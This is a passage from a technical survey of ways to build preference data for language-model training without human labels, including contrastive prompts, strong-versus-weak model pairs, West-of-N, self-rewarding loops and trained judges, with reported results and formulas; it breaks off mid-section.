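Some of these labels will be wrong, because the better source is better only on average. If the quality of each source's responses follows a bell curve of the same width, and the better source's average is one standard deviation higher, that source will write the better response in 76 percent of pairs. A wider gap makes the labels more accurate, but it can also make the sources easier to tell apart by features unrelated to quality.

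### Opposite prompts

In *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had one language model write two replies to each conversation, one after a short instruction to be harmless and the other after an instruction to be harmful. The first reply gets the label "better", and a preference model then trains on these pairs in the usual way.

The two phrases in a pair should make the responses differ on the quality being compared, but should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible to avoid introducing other differences. Yang and colleagues found that keeping the wording similar was often more important than making the contrast strong. They wrote 16 pairs of phrases for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and three for story outlines. These 20 pairs replaced human labels on about 40,000 prompts per task.

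The method is meant to help when the judge is weak. In one example, a user wants to make a damaging claim about somebody. Two ordinary responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model both went along with the user, yet the same model, acting as judge, gave one a 0.58 probability of being better. When the model was given opposite prompts, one response warned about the consequences and the other encouraged the user.

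Yang and colleagues compared the built-in labels with labels from a judge, using the same Llama model to write the responses and judge them. The first half of the table shows how often the resulting preference models agreed with the human choice in 2,000 comparisons. For the second half, the judge relabelled the pairs from the opposite prompts, and GPT-4 compared policies trained on the judge's labels with policies trained on the built-in ones.

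| Measure (%) | 7 billion parameters | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **Match with human choices** | | |
| Harmlessness, judge's labels | 35.6 | 45.7 |
| Harmlessness, built-in labels | 52.4 | 55.9 |
| Helpfulness, judge's labels | 60.6 | 66.2 |
| Helpfulness, built-in labels | 64.4 | 66.7 |
| **Built-in labels preferred to the judge's labels on the same pairs** | | |
| Harmlessness | 86.0 | 54.6 |
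| Helpfulness | 86.3 | 47.3 |
| Story outlines | 88.8 | 36.4 |

The smaller model was much better at writing a bad response on request than at recognizing one. With the larger model, most of the advantage disappeared, and on story outlines the judge's labels gave better results. Human raters comparing the policies from the two full methods saw a similar change. On helpfulness, where the two scores add up to 9, built-in labels led by 5.88 to 3.12 with the smaller model and by 4.51 to 4.49 with the larger one. Current judges are far more capable than either model, so accuracy is no longer a strong reason to prefer opposite prompts. Even the best harmlessness result was only six points better than chance.

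### A stronger model over a weaker one

Another way to know the label in advance is to have two models answer the same prompt and always mark the stronger model's answer as preferred. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early Intel dataset in which GPT-4's answers were marked as preferred over those of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. In data like this, the preferred answer is usually better than anything the policy could write, so the policy could also learn by imitating it.

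In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even when the preferred one is worse than what it already writes. They first tested this on a trivial feature, the number of bold section headings. A small Llama model used 5.9 headings per response on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it instead with direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 1.1.

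The experiment supports the hypothesis and also shows its main danger. The policy learned which direction to move in, but the pairs contained no information about when to stop. It would presumably respond in the same way to any other consistent difference between the better and worse responses.

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an open model. Its developers had collected strong models' responses to 271,000 prompts and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to rate the responses. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, but took the preferred response from a small model and the rejected one from an even smaller model of the same family. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks.

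| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters over 0.5 billion | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion over 1 billion | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen pairs, relabelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5 percent of the best Qwen pairs, and its corrections to the rest did not improve the average score. This is good evidence that these pairs did not need a judge. But most of the benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following. A larger model is usually better at these, but its size doesn't show whether people prefer its tone or its handling of a political question.

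Across all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, the policy's scores rose with the average quality gap between the paired responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on pairs from the 72-billion-parameter model and either the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the policy worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that both responses were much better than the policy's own, so training it to avoid the rejected response discouraged good behaviour.

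### Why weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on its angle to the correct direction. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of that angle for the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. Training can improve the student if

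$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, s > 0$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points towards the student's existing errors. Suppose the cosines are 0.7 for the student and 0.5 and 0.3 for the teachers. The student is then right 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 and 60 percent for the teachers. The first term is 0.2 × 0.51, or 0.102, so the student can still improve if $s$ is below about 0.15.

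In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so $s$ is usually small. Training must also stop before the student learns the teachers' errors. The proof covers most pairs of teachers, but real language models often share training data and tendencies, so their errors may be related.

### Use in open models

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports using this method to train an open reasoning model on 200,000 pairs, in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. Training Olmo further to imitate the larger Qwen model had made it worse, but training it to prefer that model's responses to very poor ones still helped. *TurnWise* (2026) applies the method to longer conversations, preferring GPT-4.1's responses to GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

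In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the method on mathematical reasoning. Training an 8-billion-parameter policy on pairs from models with 7 and 3 billion parameters improved it about as much as training it on pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, whose answers a checker had marked right or wrong. In another experiment, they used a single model's responses and varied whether the preferred and rejected answers were correct. Preferring right answers to wrong ones raised the policy's mathematics score from about 71.1 to 73.0 percent. Preferring one wrong answer to another raised it to 71.9 percent, and even preferring wrong answers to right ones gave some improvement.

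They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. They may be right, but the gains from reversed labels suggest that some of the improvement came from preference training itself, whatever the labels. The direction of the labels had a clearer effect when Geng and colleagues trained a Llama model to prefer its own responses to a smaller model's. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, but with the labels reversed it fell to 63.2 instead.

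Model size can also be an unreliable guide to which response is better. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked seven model pairs against known answers. The larger model was right more often, by 14 to 16 percentage points on search tasks and 6 to 8 on reasoning, but in most response pairs both answers were wrong. Training on data from another pair, search models with 7 and 3 billion parameters, lowered the student's score on one test by 1.3 points.

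### The best and worst of N responses

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, used a single source for both responses and chose a pair that an existing preference model could label with confidence. The name combines "best of N" and "worst of N". The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a base preference model on human comparisons.
2. Sample N responses to each new prompt from the policy.
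3. Keep the responses that the base model ranks highest and lowest, and label the highest as better.
4. Train a new preference model on the human pairs and the new pairs together.

Suppose the policy writes four responses and the base model scores them 2.1, 0.9, 0.7 and −0.4. For the middle two, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 0.55 that the higher-scoring response is better, so the label has a 45 percent chance of being wrong if the model's probabilities are accurate. For the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, the probability is 0.92, and the chance of a wrong label is 8 percent. The average chance over all six possible pairs is 24 percent.

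Pace and colleagues also prove that if the base model's probability is never more than $\varepsilon$ from the true one, then as N grows, the chance that the extreme pair has the correct label is at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$. The base model gives this pair at least as high a probability as any other, including the pair with the clearest true preference. Its estimate for each of those two pairs can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, so the extreme pair's true probability is at most $2\varepsilon$ below that of the clearest pair.

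The guarantee requires an error limit that holds for every pair, but selecting extreme scores tends to pick out the base model's larger errors. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the guarantee is only 60 percent. But in the experiments, label accuracy as measured by GPT-4 kept rising up to 64 responses.

### West-of-N and additional human labels

For their main test, Pace and colleagues used 64,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained the base model on half of these comparisons and generated new pairs for the prompts in the other half. The table shows how often each preference model matched held-out human choices. It also shows how often the summary it picked from 64 beat a random one, according to a separate model trained on human labels.

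| Training data | Match with people (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human labels | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| Plus pairs of two random responses | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| Plus the best response and a random one | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Plus the best and worst of 64 | 72.5 | 90.4 |

Labelling random pairs made the preference model slightly worse because it learned the base model's mistakes. The extreme pairs improved it by 1.6 points, or about 2.3 percent. Pace and colleagues compare this with an earlier project, in which doubling the human data produced a gain of about 1 percent. West-of-N also matched or beat a preference model trained on all the human labels.

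The method therefore replaced half of the human labels in this experiment, but it still needed about 32,000 to train the base model. The comparison also varied which summaries were labelled. The additional human labels covered older summaries from other models, while West-of-N used the policy's own summaries, which were far more typical of what the preference model would later score. Human labels for those summaries might have produced an even larger gain, but the experiment did not test this.

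The base model can also learn from a judge's labels. Pace and colleagues trained it this way, with no human comparisons, and found that West-of-N performed about as well as it did with a base model trained on human labels. The gains were smaller when the base model was less accurate.

### UltraFeedback: many writers and one judge

For each of about 64,000 prompts, UltraFeedback sampled responses from four of 17 language models and had GPT-4 rate them. Users of the dataset commonly treat the highest-rated response as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. Using many models makes large differences in quality likely, but the label depends on GPT-4's ratings, so a good answer from a weak model can still be labelled as preferred.

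*UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that a 13-billion-parameter preference model trained only on its GPT-4 ratings matched human choices 66.8 percent of the time on average across four benchmarks. Adding other open preference datasets raised accuracy by 3 to 4 percent, so those datasets contained useful information that the GPT-4 ratings lacked.

The Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 teams followed a similar recipe, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) includes UltraFeedback among five widely used open datasets for DPO. Researchers have also reused parts of it for other purposes. Geng and colleagues kept only responses from models weaker than the ones they were training. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the preferred responses lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. The Olmo 3 team reused 32,778 of the prompts but generated new responses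 with their two Qwen models, because too few open reasoning models were available to form a varied pool.

### When style reveals the label

If one model always writes the preferred response, any habit of that model predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for this. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of responses with some irrelevant feature, such as bold text, from the preferred and rejected models. Someone who looked only at that feature could guess the label correctly with probability

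$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the larger model's response is always labelled as better, and the larger model uses bold text in 80 percent of responses while the smaller one uses it in 30 percent. A rule that picks the response with bold text, and guesses when both or neither have it, would match the label 75 percent of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce this figure. Two models can also use a feature equally often on average but differ within each subject. For example, the larger model might use more headings in mathematics and fewer in programming, and a policy that can tell the subjects apart could learn both habits.

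When many models supply the responses and each appears on both sides, their differences in style partly cancel out. Curci and colleagues found that the preferred response was longer in 55 percent of pairs in a dataset with many writers and a judge, compared with 82 percent for two Qwen3 models and 87 percent for two Gemma 2 models. In pairs from OLMo 2 models, length did not distinguish the preferred response, but other features did. On answers to mathematics problems, a simple classifier that used only formatting separated the two sides with a score of 83 percent for an OLMo 2 pair and 100 percent for another pair (chance is 50 percent).

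These datasets also produced worse policies. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points across four benchmarks with the original judged data, but the same model lost an average of 0.14 points when Curci and colleagues regenerated the responses with a single pair of models. Policies learned to separate the single-pair responses more accurately during training, by a margin of about 27 percent, but what they learned about the pairs did not help them answer questions.

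This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, whose response pairs from small Qwen models matched judged data for both Tülu and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The two teams used different student models and different pairs of models to generate the responses, which may explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, developers should test a model pair on a small scale before relying on it.

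Curci and colleagues did not retrain with the stylistic differences removed, so they have not shown that style caused the losses. They tested a partial remedy by drawing responses from nine models ranked by benchmark score, without a judge. Average gains rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one policy and from 0.82 to 2.00 for another. A third policy improved less and a fourth did not improve. The results remained well below those with judged data.

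Opposite prompts carry a similar risk. *Icon$^{2}$* (2025) argues that asking for helpful and unhelpful responses can leave surface patterns in them that a policy learns instead of the intended preference. The similar prompt wording that Yang and colleagues recommend should reduce these patterns, but it cannot guarantee that the responses differ in only one respect.

### Pairs that are too easy

A policy trained with DPO, like a preference model, learns little from a pair whose label it already predicts confidently. If style alone makes the label predictable, training does little to teach the policy anything else.

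Wang, Chen and colleagues found that in safety training, when GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses and the policy wrote the rejected ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. They then used 100 prompts to try to provoke harmful answers, which GPT-4o graded. The table shows how often the prompts succeeded.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Mistral 7B v0.3 (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) |
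|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's response over the policy's own | 56 | 52 | 66 |
| Best and worst from 11 models | 30 | 5 | 39 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 27 | 25 | 41 |
| Best and worst of the policy's own responses | 16 | 3 | 29 |

A reward model chose the best and worst responses. With 100 prompts, differences under about ten points could be due to chance, but the gap between the first and last rows is much larger for all three policies. The choice of pairs made little difference on general benchmarks, so a developer who tested only general ability would have missed the problem.

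The results of *More is Less* are consistent with Curci and colleagues' finding that more writers help, despite the paper's title. A varied pool was safer than a fixed pairing with a stronger model, and the policy's own responses were safer still.

It is less clear which shortcut the policies learned. A Llama 2 model trained to prefer human-chosen responses to its own had an attack success rate of 51 percent. The rate was 49 percent after matching the average lengths of the two sides, 60 percent after removing formatting marks, and 53 percent after matching the responses' relevance. Removing the obvious differences one at a time therefore does not reliably fix the problem. Pairs that are nearly impossible to tell apart also gave poorer results, probably because their labels contain too little information about safety.

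### Pairs the current policy would not write

A response is on-policy if the policy being trained generated it, and off-policy if it came from another model or an earlier version of the policy. Pairs from two outside models are off-policy from the start, while West-of-N pairs start on-policy because the policy generates every candidate.

*CroCo* (2026) compared preference training on a multilingual model's own responses with training on another model's. Preference training on its own responses improved a 9-billion-parameter model in 10 of 14 settings. When a 3-billion-parameter model supplied the responses instead, the largest gain was 1.7 points, and many results were flat or slightly negative. The paper attributes the difference to the source of the responses and not to their quality, although the outside model was also much smaller.

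Off-policy pairs can still work, as the results with Tülu and Olmo show. But much of the training signal may go towards correcting mistakes that the policy does not make, and the policy's own mistakes may go uncorrected. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses the usual remedy, which is to sample a new batch from the current policy after each update and train on that.

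Pace and colleagues repeated West-of-N after reinforcement learning, using each preference model to label the data for the next. This let them label the policy's new responses without further human comparisons. The later models chose better summaries from the current policy's output but agreed less often with the original human comparisons. Those comparisons covered summaries that the policy no longer produced, so a preference model could become more useful even as its agreement with them fell.

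## Training judges, and models that judge their own responses

Most of the judges described so far were general-purpose language models that developers used without further training. Developers can also train a judge on comparisons with known answers. This produces a generative preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses, writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict such as "A" or "B". An ordinary preference model outputs a single number instead of text. Because a generative one still writes text, it can work through a comparison step by step and give reasons that people can check.

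### Learning to write a verdict

The simplest way to train such a judge is to have it predict the right letter immediately. Training it to reason first is harder, because preference datasets record choices but not the reasons for them. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, had the judge produce its own reasons:

1. The judge writes several explanations of the same comparison, each ending in a verdict.
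2. The researchers check each verdict against the label in the dataset.
3. An explanation that led to the right verdict becomes the preferred text, and one that led to the wrong verdict becomes the rejected text.
4. DPO trains the judge on these pairs of explanations.

The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned using human preferences. On new pairs from the dataset used in training, Bradley–Terry models were 9 to 36 percent more accurate, in relative terms, than untrained judges. On UltraFeedback, the untrained judge scored 67.8 percent and the Bradley–Terry model about 74 percent. On UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, programming and logic, they scored 68.8 and about 94 percent. The trained judge matched the Bradley–Terry model on UltraFeedback, with 73.9 percent, and came close to it on UltraInteract, with 90.2 percent.

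The trained judge beat the Bradley–Terry models by 10 to 45 percent on unfamiliar tasks from RewardBench. After training on UltraInteract, the Bradley–Terry model did worse than chance on RewardBench's reasoning questions, while the trained judge scored 87.2 percent and the untrained judge 76.6 percent. Training lowered the judge's accuracy on the other RewardBench questions from 78.0 to 75.0 percent.

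In one example of what the judge learned, a user asked for two animals that live in the ocean. One response named a dolphin and a shark, and the other listed sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge preferred the longer list because it gave more detail. The trained judge also noted the extra detail, but chose the first response because the user had asked for two animals.

Mahan and colleagues describe the result as matching human judgements, but the UltraFeedback labels came from GPT-4. On that dataset, the experiment shows that a small judge can learn a larger model's preferences and apply them to new material, but not that it learned what people prefer.

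The method also depended on the rejected explanations. When the researchers trained the judge only to imitate explanations that had led to the right verdict, it scored 67.4 percent on UltraFeedback, no better than before. This may be because a guess between two options is right half the time, so many of those explanations were poor. *Judging the Justification* (2026) addresses this by training a judge on the quality of its justification as well as its verdict, and reports consistent gains over training on the verdict alone.

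### Reasoning judges since 2025

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a model that can judge any number of responses to a prompt. It first writes its own criteria for that prompt, then critiques each response and scores it from 1 to 10.

The researchers first sample many judgements for each prompt, discard the wrong ones, drop prompts that the judge always gets right, and train the judge to imitate what remains. They then use reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the response labelled best gets a strictly higher score than every other, and −1 otherwise. The method still needs these labels, which can come from any preference dataset or from answers that a program has checked, but nobody has to write reasons or principles by hand.

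Removing the principles lowered the judge's average score across four benchmarks from 69.9 to 67.5. But writing principles does not automatically help an untrained judge. GPT-4o scored 76.1 percent on difficult chat comparisons without principles and 75.9 percent with its own. It scored 77.8 percent with a filtered set, but the researchers had kept only principles that led to the known right answer, so the filter supplied some information about the labels.

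Written judgements vary from one attempt to the next, and the researchers use this variation to improve accuracy by sampling up to 32 judgements and adding up each response's scores. Suppose four judgements give one response 7, 8, 7 and 6, and another 7, 7, 6 and 6. The first and last judgements are ties, but the totals are 28 and 26. A separate model, trained to recognize correct judgements, can discard the less reliable half before the scores are added. The table compares versions of the judge with a Bradley–Terry model, all built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and trained on compatible data.

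| Accuracy (%) | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, correct answers | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Sum of 32 judgements | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| Sum of the best 16 of 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The judge that writes critiques scores higher on average, but the Bradley–Terry model scores higher on both parts of PPE, even when the judge writes 32 critiques for each comparison. The Bradley–Terry model's lead is largest on questions with checkable answers, where one might expect reasoning to help most. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, writes long chains of reasoning but did worse on a sample of 300 RewardBench cases than a 236-billion-parameter model that had been through only the first stage of training.

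These scores are now old. The strongest untrained judge tested by Cao and colleagues in 2026 scored 93.5 percent on JudgeBench, so a developer with access to such a model may gain little accuracy by training a smaller one. Researchers have also made the tests harder. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes RewardBench 2, in which most of the 1,865 cases have one good response and three bad ones, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time rather than half.

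Newer work also tries to reduce the computation used for reasoning. The judge in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) makes five quick attempts in parallel and writes out its reasoning only when they do not agree closely enough, with a threshold of 0.8. This saves computation on easy comparisons, but when the quick attempts agree on a wrong answer, the judge skips the reasoning that might have corrected it.

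### An accurate judge can train a worse policy

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether more accurate judges train better policies for creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This evaluator agreed with the votes on 79 percent of new pairs. They then used it to relabel other pairs of human-written stories and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its labels. Some judges learned by imitation to give only a verdict, while others learned by reinforcement learning to reason first. All the human evidence about quality therefore came from Reddit votes, apart from what the Qwen3 models had learned earlier.

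Judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers used each judge to train a policy with online DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy trained on the pair unless the verdicts cancelled out. In seven of eight matched settings, the judge that gave only a verdict produced the better policy at its peak, according to the large evaluator.

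When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961, and the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803. On the standard Elo scale, the higher-rated policy would win about 71 percent of direct comparisons. With further training, the reasoning judge's policy fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge. Some judges taken from partway through training also produced better policies than more accurate judges from the end of training.

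The experiment does not show that reasoning itself was harmful, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods. The evaluator was a verdict-only model trained by imitation, like the judges that did best, so it may have shared some of their mistakes and favoured them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that using the same family of judge for training and evaluation makes the test circular, and recommends a different judge, a set of human labels or checkable answers. Raychev and colleagues tried a different learned judge on a limited scale, with inconclusive results. Their work is still good evidence that a developer cannot choose a judge by accuracy alone, as Xie and colleagues also found for small rubric judges.

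*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a model for Indian languages against a judge that reasoned over two responses, then scored and ranked them. The training improved the model's knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but the model also began to wrap short answers in full sentences. On tasks that called for English output, the share written in the right script fell from 98.6 to 24.5 percent, often because the model copied the Indian-language source. The developers had compared the judge only with labels from other models, not with the preferences of people who speak the languages, and they left the judge-trained version out of their release.

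### One round of the self-rewarding loop

A language model that can both write and judge responses can, in principle, produce its own preference data. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, starting from the version of Llama 2 70B without instruction tuning.

The researchers began with human data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The model learned to follow instructions from 3,200 human-written examples. It learned to judge from 1,630 more, in which people had ranked several responses to the same prompt. These rankings came without explanations, so the model wrote its own explanations and scores, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with the human ranking.

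Each round then had five steps:

1. A language model writes new prompts. In the main experiments this was Llama 2-Chat, a separate model that did not change between rounds.
2. The current policy writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same policy judges each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest averages form a preference pair. If all four scores are equal, the researchers discard the prompt.
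5. The policy trains on the pairs with DPO and becomes both writer and judge in the next round.

If the four responses have averages of 4.0, 3.3, 3.3 and 2.7, the first becomes the preferred response and the last the rejected one. The first round produced 3,964 such pairs and the second 6,942.

GPT-4 compared the resulting models on 256 prompts. The model after one round beat the starting model on 55.5 percent of prompts, lost on 11.7 percent and tied on the rest. The model after two rounds beat the one-round model on 47.7 percent and lost on 12.5 percent. Blind comparisons by members of the research team on 50 prompts also favoured the later models.

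The judge also improved, mostly from training on the human rankings. Its agreement with people on how to order pairs of responses rose from 65.1 to 78.7 percent after that training, then to 80.4 and 81.7 percent over two rounds of the loop. Those rounds included no new examples of judging, so the last three points may reflect a general improvement in following instructions.

The loop needed no new human preference labels, but it relied on outside models. Claude 2 compared successive versions of the model during training, and the researchers used its choices to decide when to stop. Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the prompts, had learned from more than a million human annotations.

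Average answer length more than doubled over the two rounds, which may have raised the scores GPT-4 gave. On a ten-point test, scores improved less in mathematics, programming and reasoning (from 3.83 to 4.17) than in writing, humanities and similar subjects (from 8.55 to 9.10). On a separate test of school mathematics, accuracy fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the loop mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge, and they expect the improvement to level off.

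### When judging one's own work can help

A model can learn from its own judgments, even without new information, if it can recognize which of its responses are better. Its responses vary, and it does not always give the best answer it can write, so training on these judgments can teach it to give its better answers more often.

A simple calculation shows what this requires. Suppose a share $q$ of the policy's answers are right. When one answer in a pair is right and the other wrong, the judge picks the right one with probability $a$. Drawing two answers and keeping the judge's choice gives a right answer with probability $q^2 + 2q(1-q)a$, so the improvement is

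$$q(1-q)(2a-1)$$

With $q = 0.6$ and $a = 0.75$, the share of right answers rises from 60 to 72 percent. To raise this share, the judge only has to choose correctly more than half the time between answers that the policy has already written. It doesn't need the right answer in advance or the ability to write a better one.

The formula also shows when the loop fails. If the policy almost never gets a question right, $q(1-q)$ is close to zero, because there are hardly any right answers to select. If the judge is guessing, $2a-1$ is zero. If the judge shares the policy's mistake, $2a-1$ is negative and selection makes the policy worse. For example, a model might usually name Sydney as the capital of Australia, both when it answers and when it judges. If it writes the right answer 10 percent of the time, and picks the right answer over the wrong one 10 percent of the time, one selection reduces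 the share of right answers from 10 percent to 2.8 percent.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop that makes the same point in a purer form. The reward for a response is the log-probability that the policy already gives it, so there is no written verdict at all. In the DPO derivation given earlier, the best new policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\tau}$. If the reference is the current policy $\pi$ and the reward is $\log \pi$, this becomes

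$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{1+1/\tau}$$

If the policy gives the two possible answers to a question probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then with $\tau = 1$ the first answer's probability rises to 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three. The loop turns a slight preference into near-certainty whether the answer is right or wrong. This helps if the model's most likely answers tend to be good, and it can make the model more reliable without teaching it anything new.

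Whether recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one depends on the task. A reader can see at once that a summary is too long, and a program can test a piece of code. Checking a mathematical argument may take as much skill as producing it, which could be one reason Yuan and colleagues saw so little improvement in mathematics. Lee and colleagues improved a policy using a judge of the same size, which supports the idea that judging can be easier than writing. Yang and colleagues tested a small Llama model that could write a harmful response on request but often failed to recognize one, which suggests that judging can also be harder. Raychev and colleagues found that verdict-only judges larger than the policy trained it better than judges of its own size. They caution that this does not mean judging is harder than writing, since a more capable judge can be useful either way.

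### Keeping the loop from stalling

In the original loop, each round trains the model to write better responses but does not directly train it to judge them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that this makes the loop stall, because the responses soon become too good for the judge to tell apart. It adds a third role for the same model, the meta-judge, which compares two judgements of one response and decides which applied the scoring rules more accurately.

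For each prompt, the policy writes seven responses and judges each one 11 times. The researchers take the response whose scores vary most, where the judge is least certain. The meta-judge compares the 11 judgements of that response in pairs, in both orders, and the best and worst judgements become the preferred and rejected texts. DPO then trains the model on these pairs of judgements along with the usual pairs of responses.

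To stop responses from growing longer each round, the researchers treat responses with nearly the same score as equally good. For example, if average scores range from 2.5 to 4.5 and the tolerance is a tenth of that range, every response above 4.3 counts as a top response. The shortest of these becomes the preferred response, and the longest response below 2.7 becomes the rejected one.

The starting model was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had trained on human demonstrations and preferences. It was then trained as a judge on the ranked Open Assistant responses that Yuan and colleagues had used. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length. Both versions of the loop use the length rule.

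| Win rate (%) | Without meta-judge | With meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| After learning to judge | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Round 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| Round 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| Round 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Round 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

Most of the improvement occurs without the meta-judge. After three rounds, the versions with and without it are less than a point apart, and the meta-judge's advantage appears mainly in the fourth. The test has only 805 prompts, so chance could account for a good part of that gap. The version without the meta-judge seems to be stalling by then, but one round is too little evidence that the meta-judge prevents this. The researchers also trained the judge only in the first two rounds, so the fourth-round gain would have to be a delayed effect of that training.

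Adding a meta-judge does not give the model information it lacks. If the model has learned something false, it can write the false answer, approve it as judge, and then choose that judgement as meta-judge. The meta-judge helps when the model judges carelessly or inconsistently but is capable of judging better.

A simpler obstacle, identified in *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025), is that small models asked to score two responses from 1 to 5 often give both the same score. The paper's method instead asks the model whether each response is suitable and uses the probability that it answers "Yes" as the score. In one example, a correct program for calculating Fibonacci numbers scored 0.67, and one with a wrong starting value scored 0.35. On RewardBench, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model chose correctly 77.7 percent of the time with this method and 49.8 percent with whole-number scores.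 The comparison counts ties as errors, so much of the gap may come from the coarse scale rather than worse judgement.

They then ran one round of training on Mistral 7B Instruct with 4,000 prompts. The model's average score over five benchmarks was 53.5 before training. After training, it was 48.0 with whole-number self-scores, 54.4 with "Yes" probabilities, and 53.1 when an outside preference model chose the pairs. Using "Yes" probabilities therefore avoided the drop seen with whole-number scores, but it raised the average by less than one point in a single run. The method also relied on a different question for each type of prompt. When the researchers mismatched the questions and the prompts, the Qwen model's accuracy fell to 58.4 percent. In this experiment, humans contributed the instruction data used to train the Mistral model and the wording of the questions. A second experiment started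 from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model tuned on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 human-written examples.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a mathematical solution, which can locate an error that a single score for the whole answer would hide. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains a model so that its internal ways of scoring responses agree with each other. Disagreement between them is a useful sign that a label is unreliable, but agreement is weaker evidence that the label is right, because all the scores come from the same model and can share its mistakes.

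### A game between the policy and the preference model

A policy optimized for a single preference model will exploit that model's errors. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) tries to prevent this by training the policy to do well under the least favourable preference model that still fits the labels.

Many preference models can explain the same set of comparisons almost equally well. Let $\mathcal{R}_k$ contain all those whose log-likelihood on the labels collected up to round $k$ is close to the best achievable. If $J(\pi,r)$ is the average score of policy $\pi$ under preference model $r$, the new policy is

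$$\pi^k = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_k}\ \big[J(\pi,r) - J(\pi^{k-1},r)\big]$$

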